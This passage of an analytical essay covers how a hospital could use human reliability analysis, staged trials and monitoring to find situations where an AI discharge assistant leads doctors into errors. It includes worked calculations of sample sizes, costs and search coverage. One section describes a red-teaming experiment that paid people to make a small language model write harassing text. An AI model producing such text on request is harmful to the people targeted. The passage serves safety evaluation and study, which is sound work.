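| Shift change during the wait | Any patient | Varies | Low | Use as a condition in the trial |

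The analysts merge the misleading pulse and the misleading blood pressure because both would fool a doctor in the same way. The night shift and the shift change aren't kinds of patient, so the analysts treat them as conditions under which doctors see the other cases. The four remaining kinds of case cover 500 of every 10,000 patients, and in all of them a serious illness looks mild on the screen.

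A hospital could easily rate itself too generously in the column about catching mistakes. Stein thinks the question to ask about an AI system is whether anyone will catch its errors, not whether it will make them. Having a second doctor review every discharge may add little protection if both doctors see the same green banner. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. A laboratory technician who phones about a dangerous result adds more protection, because the technician hasn't seen the banner.

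### Testing the survivors on doctors

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety depends on whether the person and the AI miss the same hazards, so even a mediocre AI can help a lot if its mistakes differ from the person's. In the paper's example, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the hazards. This argument may not be enough to let a hospital skip the trial.

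Unaided doctors are wrong in 12% of the discharge assistant's misleading cases and the assistant is wrong in 50%, so the same calculation also gives 6%. But doctors using the assistant were wrong in 45%. Multiplying the two rates assumes that doctors look just as carefully after seeing the banner, and that they admit the patient whenever either they or the assistant would have done so. Those assumptions may hold for an AI that only adds warnings to a person's finished work, but they fail for one that can reassure a doctor who was about to admit someone.

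The hospital would therefore run a trial that turns the four kinds of case into simulated patients, each with a record, test results and either an actor or a written interview. For each patient, it would randomly choose whether to show the doctor the assistant's recommendation, and it would include the same shift changes and phone calls either way.

Poorly chosen cases, recommendations or doctors could easily ruin the result. If every patient with vague symptoms turned out to be seriously ill, the doctors would soon learn to admit them all. For each dangerous case, the trial therefore needs patients who look similar but can safely go home. It also needs plenty of ordinary cases, so that the assistant is right about as often as it is in normal use. The recommendations should be the ones the assistant actually produces for these records. The doctors should have used it for some months, since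 newcomers may check its recommendations more carefully than regular users do.

Researchers have already run trials much like this one. Stein describes a large randomized study in which clinicians in 13 American states assessed written cases. Compared with the baseline, accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two drops. The study shows that the comparison is practical and that AI advice can reduce accuracy below the baseline. But the researchers biased the advice deliberately, whereas a hospital would want to study the mistakes its own assistant makes.

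Suppose the hospital's trial gives these results.

| Kind of case | Patients per 10,000 | Error without AI | Error with AI | Added errors per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague symptoms | 250 | 14% | 50% | 90 |
| First blood test too early | 100 | 10% | 45% | 35 |
| Misleading pulse or blood pressure | 100 | 12% | 43% | 31 |
| Blood thinner in a scanned letter | 50 | 6% | 24% | 9 |
| All four | 500 | 12% | 45% | 165 |

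The bottom row has the same error rates as the misleading cases in the original example, but the hospital now knows what these cases are. More than half of the added errors come from patients with vague symptoms, partly because such patients are common.

To see how the errors arise, the hospital can sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the doctor followed it. Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* suggests adding these four branches to a plant's risk model at each point where AI advises an operator. With the accuracy figures from the original example, 100 misleading cases would divide like this:

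- In 47.5, the assistant is right and the doctor follows it.
- In 2.5, the assistant is right and the doctor overrides it.
- In 42.5, the assistant is wrong and the doctor follows it.
- In 7.5, the assistant is wrong and the doctor overrides it.

Nearly all of the 45 errors come from following wrong advice, so persuading doctors to trust the assistant more would help little. But the four branches don't show how many of these errors the assistant caused, because doctors would have made some of them without it.

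### Adding up the harm

To combine the results, the hospital has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose it counts an error in the misleading cases as ten times as harmful as an error in the ordinary ones. Expected harm per patient is then

sum over contexts c of P(c) × error rate in c × weight of an error in c

Without the assistant, this is

0.95 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.12 × 10 = 0.095 + 0.060 = 0.155

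and with the assistant it is

0.95 × 0.06 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.057 + 0.225 = 0.282

Expected harm rises by 82%, although the plain error rate falls from 10.1% to about 8.0%.

The weight of ten is a judgment, and the hospital should settle on it before seeing the results. A harder problem is that the weights are assigned by context, while harm depends on what happens to the patient. Some errors in ordinary cases also send a seriously ill person home. If a fifth of ordinary errors deserved the weight of ten, the assistant would raise expected harm by only 18%, from 0.326 to 0.385. If more than about 37% of them did, the assistant would reduce harm overall, provided that it prevented serious and minor errors in the same proportion. The hospital therefore needs to know how serious the ordinary errors are before it gives up the assistant.

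If the software hid the banner in exactly the four misleading kinds of case, and doctors then decided as well as they did unaided, expected harm would be 0.057 + 0.060 = 0.117, which is lower than with the assistant always on or always off.

The software can't do this exactly, because it doesn't know which patients are seriously ill. It could hide the banner for patients who are over 75 with vague symptoms, take certain drugs, are waiting for a second test or have scanned letters on file. Many of them would be ordinary patients who lose the benefit of the advice. Even if they made up 15% of all patients, expected harm would be

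0.80 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.12 × 10 = 0.123

This is a good reason to search even when an average shows a benefit, because nobody can write such a rule without knowing which cases are misleading.

The rule would need its own test, because doctors used to the banner might take its absence as a warning, or might have lost practice at deciding without it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a similar example from aircraft. Designers who add a fire suppression system because the electronics might catch fire must then consider what happens if that system fails.

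The scenarios could also serve as training cases. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias most when operators experience deliberate failures instead of only hearing that failures are possible. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) suggests "a wild idea" for control rooms, in which a language model would randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. That might work well in a simulator, but it would be hard to justify with real patients.

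### What plants have that AI assistants lack

ATHEANA relies on the written emergency procedures that nuclear plant operators follow, which analysts can chart step by step. Doctors in an emergency department have protocols for some complaints, such as chest pain, but rely more on judgment for others, such as feeling tired. The nominal context is vaguer for complaints that depend on judgment, and analysts are more likely to disagree about what counts as a deviation.

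Plant crews also train together in a full copy of their control room. Hospitals have simulation rooms, but few could reproduce a whole department at four in the morning. However, much of the discharge decision depends on a screen and a conversation, which are easier to simulate than a reactor.

Analysts at the plant can use its risk model to estimate how often each accident should occur. A hospital probably has no such model, but its records are better for this purpose. Its doctors decide many times a day whether to send a patient home, so the hospital can count the vague symptoms and early blood tests in those records and measure how often doctors misjudge these patients, instead of asking experts to estimate the error rate.

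Plants also have the advantage of separate safety systems that deal with the consequences of a failure, which a search can't supply. Bye points out that an AI engineer may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. A plant could still use an unreliable AI component if it had these safety systems and strictly limited what the component could affect. The discharge assistant can be much less reliable than nuclear process control and still help doctors who are wrong 10% of the time by themselves. But there is no automatic system to take over if a patient with a heart attack is sent home.

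The discharge assistant is also unusually easy to search. It gives one of two answers to trained doctors in a known department. A medical chatbot can say almost anything to almost anyone, so analysts couldn't list its outputs as CESA requires. They could limit the search to advice that would do serious harm if wrong, such as "you can wait until Monday", but the chatbot could phrase this in countless ways, some vague. It would also be hard to describe a nominal context for users who range from a retired nurse to a frightened teenager.

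Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty. They write that guidance on human error mostly assumes a trained operator, but AI developers also have to consider the general public and people who use a system in ways its designers didn't intend. They also note that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where others will deploy it. The developer therefore can't do the early steps of ordinary safety engineering, such as describing the system's environment and working out how the system could cause harm there. The company that builds a product on the model has to do them.

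Bloomfield and Rushby consider these neglected steps the most important and the most likely to go wrong. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that software met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that didn't cover every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby found testing such as red teaming in the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments, but nothing about this kind of analysis. Their argument is persuasive for a tool like the discharge assistant, because the vendor and the hospital know where doctors will use it. For a general chatbot, the argument establishes who should do the analysis but doesn't explain how anyone could finish it.

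### When the assistant changes

Frequent updates are a more serious objection because they affect even the easy case. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that people get the full benefit of an AI system only if it is free to learn and change, so any analysis of how people use it will soon be out of date. They also doubt that analysts can predict the behavior of a system with millions or billions of parameters, and they expect some new types of error.

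An update would make the 45% error rate unreliable. The list of scenarios should stay useful for longer, because patients will still have heart attacks without chest pain whichever version of the assistant the hospital uses. The hospital could run each new version on the same records and repeat the trial only for the kinds of case where its recommendations had changed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly predicts that developers could often reuse parts of a first analysis, which would make later ones less work. The analysts would still need to search again for weaknesses that the new version had introduced.

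The way people use the software can also change, even if the software doesn't. Skogstad and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which users trust the system more, understand it less and take longer to step in, until they may be making the decision only officially. An analyst could easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to intervene. Stein adds that an assistant that is right 95% of the time may cause its worst failures only after users have learned that checking is usually a waste of time. A trial in the first month could therefore miss a harm that appears in the second year, so the hospital should repeat the trial occasionally even if it never updates the software.

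### Human reliability analysis for AI so far

Published applications of human reliability analysis to AI are mostly proposals and worked examples. Nuclear specialists disagree about how much the methods have to change. Bye thinks methods that start from the person's role will still work, and doubts that AI support creates kinds of failure that older automation didn't. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5* concludes that SPAR-H, ATHEANA and a newer version of IDHEAS all need changes before analysts can use them for AI-assisted operations.

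The two positions are closer than they seem, because many of the proposed changes concern the calculation of probabilities. SPAR-H, for instance, can't represent an operator's response that depends on both an earlier action and the AI's recommendation. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* suggests that ATHEANA can, through its search for error-forcing contexts, and recommends using ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, then IDHEAS to work out how people would fail in them, then SPAR-H to estimate the probabilities. A hospital that measured its error rates in a trial wouldn't need the last step.

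As of April 2026, Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* described all its error probabilities for control-room operators with AI advice as illustrative, because nobody had collected data on how often operators make mistakes when a language model advises them. It called for simulator studies before anyone relies on such numbers. The discharge assistant's figures are invented too, but medical researchers have measured the effects of wrong advice in other settings.

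Analysts have also worked backward from an accident. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) applies a method called Phoenix to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor caused automatic software to keep pushing the plane's nose down. The pilots switched off the electric controls the software was using, but the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust the stabilizer by hand. They switched the controls back on, and the software pushed the nose down again.

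The researchers compared what the crew did with the checklist for this kind of fault and found 13 failures, nine of them in carrying out an action. They also estimated how stress and distraction raised the chance of each failure. They present the study as a step toward analyzing people and AI together, but the software followed a fixed rule, and they acknowledge that someone still has to define how AI systems fail. Skogstad and colleagues also point out that AI is much easier to include in the analysis of a past event, because the analysts already know what every part of the system did. A search has to find the faulty sensor before the crash, without that knowledge.

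Some nuclear researchers are working on the AI systems themselves. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes a risk-constrained AI agent to support operators as they follow procedures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a structured way to decide how to evaluate a language model for a nuclear task. Neither paper looks for situations in which the AI's help makes operators perform worse.

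The closest medical example may be *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which discusses guide words and a newer method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for a robot that assists with mammograms. Analysts use STPA to find accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, and then write safety requirements that engineers can test, such as a time limit or a confirmation step. STPA suits the early blood test, where the laboratory, the assistant and the banner all work properly but the patient still goes home too soon. A requirement here would be that the banner never appears while a test is pending.

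*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* advises AI companies without a structured method to try STPA in a narrow setting first, to see how much work it takes and what it finds. The paper estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. A company could start the search described here in the same way. A sensible first setting would be a single emergency department using an assistant with two possible answers.

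## How much would a search cover, and what would it cost?

The emergency department's analysts came up with ten scenarios and tested four kinds of case on doctors. They can't tell what share of all harmful contexts they found, because nobody knows how many exist.

### Why nobody knows the total

Suppose the analysts apply ATHEANA's ten groups of guide words to eight elements of a scenario, such as the symptoms, the blood tests, the assistant's advice and the number of doctors on duty. This gives 80 single deviations, which a team could work through in a few days. But some of the worst scenarios combine two deviations, such as when a blood test comes too early and the shift then changes. There are 80 × 79 ÷ 2, or 3,160, pairs and 82,160 sets of three. Many of these combinations make no sense, since a pain can't be both more and less severe than expected, but someone has to check each one to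 rule it out.

The eight elements may not be the right ones either, since an analyst who never thinks of scanned letters won't apply any guide words to them.

It makes more sense to measure coverage as a share of the harm than as a share of the contexts, because analysts can always split a context further. A search that found only the patients with vague symptoms would cover one of the hospital's four harmful contexts but more than half of the errors added in them (90 of 165). The total harm is still unknown, though, because the 165 errors come only from contexts that the analysts thought of.

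### Comparing what two teams find

Analysts can estimate what they have missed by having two teams search separately. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see how many animals in a second catch have tags. If the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards, and N₁₂ of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

With 20 and 30 hazards, 15 of them in common, the estimate is 40.

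*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome) applied this formula to two contractors competing to supply the British military with the same equipment. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two teams of five at a London service for patients on blood thinners. One team used guide words and "what if" questions for two hours. The other spent six hours asking how each step of the work could fail.

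| Search | First team | Second team | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military equipment, halfway through | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Military equipment, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Blood-thinner service | 61 | 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |

By the end, the contractors together seem to have found nearly everything. But a different auditor compared their lists at each stage, so part of the increase in overlap may come from later auditors matching hazards more generously. Deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard is hard. At the blood-thinner service, two researchers independently compared the lists and agreed only moderately.

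The formula also assumes that every harmful context is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 harmful contexts, and each of two teams finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each team finds 45, and on average they have 32.5 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 62. The teams would believe that together they had found 92% of the contexts, when they had found 58%.

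Something like this probably happened at the blood-thinner service. Investigations of past incidents had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a major danger, yet both teams largely missed it, and neither mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling. Both had worked from the same diagram of tasks, which left out anything beyond the service's direct control, so even 190 is probably too low. A small overlap is good evidence that a search is incomplete, but a large one is much weaker evidence that it is finished.

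Adding searchers helps. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same recordings of people using a product. Together they found 93 problems, but all four noticed only 20% of them, and 46% were noticed by only one evaluator. People inventing scenarios have no recording to guide them, so they would probably differ even more.

### New finds and planted failures

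A team could also track how often it finds something new. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) adapts an old estimator for this purpose. If n user reports include s defects that appear only once, s ÷ n estimates the chance that the next report will describe a defect that no one has reported before. With 200 reports and 12 such defects, that chance is about 6%.

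In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%. The estimate fell below the true chance in 43% of the simulated samples, so it is an upper bound only on average.

The estimator needs reports from ordinary users, who meet common defects more often than rare ones. A search team usually records each scenario only once, so every scenario would count as a one-off and the estimate would be 100%. If the team stops finding new scenarios, it may just have run out of ideas.

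Software testers have trouble checking similar estimators because they almost never know the true total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) proposes generating artificial programs whose true total is known. A hospital could do something similar by asking an engineer to plant faults in a copy of the assistant, or by withholding its records of past incidents from the analysts. It would then count how many of the planted faults or past incidents the analysts' scenarios included.

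Caseley and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the chemical industry's guide-word method identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports. This is probably the most useful way to measure a search, because it checks the results against an outside record. The measure is imprecise when the numbers are small, so a team that found 8 of 10 planted faults might have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, since somebody has already thought of them.

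### A clean record in chosen scenarios

Suppose a hospital reviews 300 randomly chosen decisions by doctors using the assistant and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n (the "rule of three"), so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1%.

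The rule doesn't work for 300 scenarios that analysts devised, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of the hospital's patients. The analysts were looking for trouble, but that makes the bound safer only if they looked in the right places. If all 300 scenarios involve tired or interrupted doctors, and the assistant's weakness is that it can't read scanned letters, the analysts might find no errors, however often the letters cause them.

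### Paying searchers to spread out

Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, reports two experiments with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet on paying searchers extra for finding things that others haven't. In these experiments, 1,075 people tried to make a small language model write harassing text. Some received a bonus based only on how harassing the text was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The others received a bonus based on that score multiplied by a novelty score, which measured how much the text differed from what the group had already found.

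The novelty bonus lowered the average harassment score from 0.22 to 0.16 in one experiment and from 0.24 to 0.19 in the other, while the novelty of the texts hardly changed. Participants varied their prompts slightly more, but this didn't lead to more varied results. Low pay doesn't explain the bonus's failure, because in the second experiment the novelty score could only increase the bonus.

Among texts that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, those from the novelty group were somewhat more varied. The researchers therefore recommend requiring a minimum level of harmfulness before awarding a bonus for novelty. This is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the bonus affected which texts passed the threshold, so the comparison was no longer randomized.

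The more successful half of the participants produced nearly all the useful results, so a hospital should probably put more effort into choosing good searchers than into designing a bonus. It could also assign one team to study the patients, another the software, and another the staffing.

### How many decisions does a test need?

Once the analysts have a scenario, they need enough decisions to tell harm from chance. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. For error rates p₁ without the AI and p₂ with it, the number of decisions in each group is about

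n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise in errors from 12% to 45%, n is 26 decisions per group. If the testers stage the misleading cases, they need 52 decisions in all. If they sample patients at random and 5% of the cases are misleading, they need 26 ÷ 0.05, or 520, in each group. For a context that covers one patient in 1,000, they would need 26,000 in each group.

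Smaller harms cost much more to detect. Detecting a rise from 12% to 20% would take about 326 staged decisions in each group. A search on a modest budget will therefore find situations where advice badly misleads people, but may miss those where it makes their decisions slightly worse.

An ordinary trial of the discharge assistant would need about 2,800 decisions in each group to detect the average drop in the error rate, from 10.1% to about 8.0%. Each group would then include about 140 misleading cases, more than enough to reveal the harm if somebody knew to analyze them separately.

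These figures assume that every decision is independent. If one doctor makes ten decisions, they will resemble each other, because some doctors trust the assistant more than others. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per doctor and ρ measures how alike they are. With ten decisions and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 26 becomes 50 if half the doctors see the advice and half don't. Randomizing each doctor's cases would reduce the problem, but doctors would still differ in how they respond to advice.

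If 52 doctors all judge the same written case, the testers learn a lot about that patient but little about similar patients, so each scenario needs several versions.

### Testing many scenarios at once

False alarms are as much a problem here as in a trial's subgroups. If a hospital tests 40 harmless scenarios at the 5% level, it should expect about two. (The test looks for differences in either direction, so one of the two will probably look like a benefit.)

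The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 40. This changes 1.96 in the formula to about 3.23, which raises the number of decisions in each group from 26 to 54 and the total for all 40 scenarios from 2,080 to 4,320.

Retesting can require fewer decisions. Suppose that four of the 40 scenarios are harmful, and that the hospital starts with 35 decisions in each group, which gives 90% power. It then repeats the test with new doctors for every scenario that looked harmful, usually four or five. The two rounds take about 3,100 decisions in total, and each harmful scenario has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of looking harmful in both. A harmless one would rarely do so. The second test also gives a less biased estimate of the harm.

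### Random cases are seldom the relevant ones

Wrong advice from an AI can spoil a decision only if the person would have been right without it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's answers with those of more than 420 members of the public on 1,886 questions in areas such as science, factual knowledge and spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. At that rate, a tester would have to draw about 290 questions at random to get 26 of this kind.

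The AI's confidence was little help in finding these questions, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Harm is possible on such questions but not certain. In another part of the study, people saw the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI was right. It also rose by 5 points when the AI was wrong, though chance could explain that increase. The wrong suggestions distracted some people from reasoning carefully but didn't reduce accuracy on average. People working alone got only 28% of these questions right, so there were few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change.

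Doctors judging patients are right far more often than that. In the discharge assistant's misleading cases, which make up 5% of all patients, unaided doctors are right 88% of the time and the assistant is wrong half the time. If their errors are unrelated, the doctor is right and the assistant is wrong for 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.88, or 2.2%, of all patients. A tester who sampled patients at random would spend nearly all of the doctors' time on other cases.

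### Do staged failures put doctors on their guard?

Staging saves money by making misleading cases more frequent, but that frequency is also its main weakness. Doctors who see the assistant fail every few minutes will start checking it, so the trial could understate the harm. They might also stop trusting it altogether and ignore its good advice.

The ordinary cases in the trial help limit this. Suppose each doctor sees 20 patients, including one of each of the four misleading kinds. The assistant gets half of the misleading cases right, so it makes only about two mistakes on them per session. With 52 doctors, 26 decide on each kind of case with the advice and 26 without it. Each doctor makes only one decision per kind, which also avoids most of the problem of repeated decisions. The trial takes 1,040 decisions instead of 208, but the 832 ordinary ones show what the assistant does for most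 patients.

Misleading cases would still make up 20% of the session instead of the usual 5%. To find out whether this matters, the hospital could give some doctors a session with only one misleading case and compare their decisions on it with the other doctors' decisions. It could also look separately at the first misleading case each doctor sees, before the doctor has had much reason to become suspicious.

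A simulation can't fully reproduce the behavior of a doctor who has used the assistant for two years without noticing a mistake. Trial participants are more vigilant than that doctor, so a trial that finds harm is convincing, but finding no harm is less reassuring.

### Do chosen scenarios exaggerate the harm?

Testers look for situations that mislead people, so the harm they find isn't typical. This is a problem only if someone assumes it is. If accuracy falls by 33 points in 5% of cases, overall accuracy falls by less than 2 points, and the hospital should report both the loss in those cases and the overall loss.

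The objection that staged cases are worse than the real ones they represent is harder to answer. Someone writing a case about an 81-year-old with vague symptoms may leave out clues that would be present with a real patient, such as gray skin or a worried daughter. Testers can reduce this risk by drawing cases at random from the records that fit the scenario. They can also allow a margin for error. Even if the real loss were half the loss measured in the staged cases, the misleading cases would still add about 80 errors per 10,000 patients.

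Testers can also exaggerate by combining bad conditions. Engineers sometimes do this deliberately. In *Statistics for Testing Under Adverse Conditions*, Pease, Anderson and colleagues (2019) prove that, under specific assumptions, setting every input to a bad value produces a similarly bad result. For example, if all the inputs follow normal distributions and are at least at their 95th percentiles, the result is at the 95th percentile.

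The result doesn't carry over easily, because an engineer usually knows whether more heat is bad for a pump, while a tester often can't say whether an interruption will make a doctor careless or prompt a second look. Extreme combinations are also rare. If three unrelated conditions each occur on one night in 20, all three occur together on one night in 8,000. Testers should therefore estimate how often a combination happens before they pay doctors to face it.

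### What participants cost

Members of the public are cheap to recruit. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) recruited 1,045 Americans for a 20-minute experiment and paid them an average of $4 each, or about $4,200 in all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) estimates that a study with 750 people in hour-long sessions would cost $11,000 to $15,000, including software and human facilitators.

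Professionals usually cost more, though some published payments are modest. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) paid twelve doctoral-level social scientists $40 each for a session of about 70 minutes. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) paid people with medical training to have two short conversations with a simulated patient and fill in questionnaires. They received $25 if the researchers recruited them directly and $42 if a recruitment firm did.

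Long tasks are much more expensive. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes 43 researchers who each spent roughly 100 hours carrying out a research idea, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. Their pay comes to about $114,000 in total.

If each case in the discharge trial took five minutes and doctors received $150 an hour, the rate METR first paid software developers, the 52 doctors would work about 87 hours in total and cost $13,000. Testing 40 scenarios in the same way, without correcting for false alarms, would take 520 doctors and $130,000, so discarding weak scenarios early would save money.

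The search may cost more than the trial. Each of the military contractors spent about 350 hours listing hazards, setting safety criteria and writing up an initial safety case, which would cost $52,500 at $150 an hour. The two workshops at the blood-thinner service took only about 10 and 28 hours of the participants' time, but nine of the ten participants said they needed longer. A hospital would probably need something in between, since it has only one screen to study but would also have to write the cases.

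Paying participants too little, or in the wrong way, can spoil the results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with an AI's help. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they paid, and 41 of the 88 studies that described payments offered only a flat fee. A worker on a flat fee loses no money by accepting whatever the AI suggests. A bonus for correct answers might make workers check the AI's suggestions more carefully than a busy doctor would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends payments that make participants about as motivated as the people they represent.

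Researchers can save money by taking part in their own studies. All five participants in the *Life After Benchmark Saturation* study were researchers on it. But the paper acknowledges that people who know what a study is meant to find may behave differently.

The engineers behind the nurse experiment acknowledge in AI Frontiers that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests, and they are developing software to help write test cases faster. Sharing cases would also help. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standardized task libraries among the solutions that emerged from its interviews. Ten hospitals with the same assistant could split the cost of one set of cases. They could also reuse the unaided doctors' answers after the assistant was updated, but they would lose some of the protection of random assignment because the two groups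 of doctors would have worked at different times.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the assistant is in use, the hospital can watch for patients who go home and return seriously ill within a few days. Monitoring avoids the problems of staged cases because staff are making real decisions under their usual workload and with their usual level of trust in the assistant. It can also reveal scenarios that no analyst imagined.

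The 2026 paper *After Cheap Discovery* describes the escape rate, which in software security is the share of flaws that people first discover after a product is in use. The same measure would be useful here. If the hospital's search found four harmful contexts and its staff later noticed two more, the escape rate would be two in six. A low rate can mean that the search was good or that nobody is watching closely, so the hospital should also review a random sample of discharges.

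To learn whether the assistant causes errors, the hospital would still have to hide the recommendation at random, but it could do so for only 5% of patients. Among 10,000 patients, about 25 of the misleading cases would then be decided without advice and 475 with it. That is enough to estimate a 33-point loss to within about 14 points, if the hospital learns what happened to the patients and knows which cases to group together.

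The great drawback of monitoring is that patients suffer the harm before anyone detects it. If the harm could be serious, a hospital has good reason to pay for a search before it installs the assistant, and then to monitor for harms the search missed.

The table compares the methods on a type of case that occurs in 1% of patients and in which the assistant raises the error rate from 12% to 45%.

| | Search followed by a staged trial | Trial with randomly chosen cases | Monitoring after deployment |
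| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions needed | 1,040, which also cover three other kinds of case | 5,200 | No extra decisions |
| Doctors' pay at $150 an hour | $13,000 | $65,000 | None |
| Other main cost | Hundreds of hours of analysts' time | Finding out the right answer for thousands of cases | Tracing patients, and harm that happens before anyone notices |
| What it can establish | That advice makes decisions worse in a scenario someone thought of | The average effect, and the effect in fairly common kinds of case | How often errors occur in real use, and whether advice causes them if some patients are randomly assigned to have it hidden |
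| What it leaves unknown | How many harmful contexts remain | Effects in rare contexts | Errors whose consequences the hospital never hears about |
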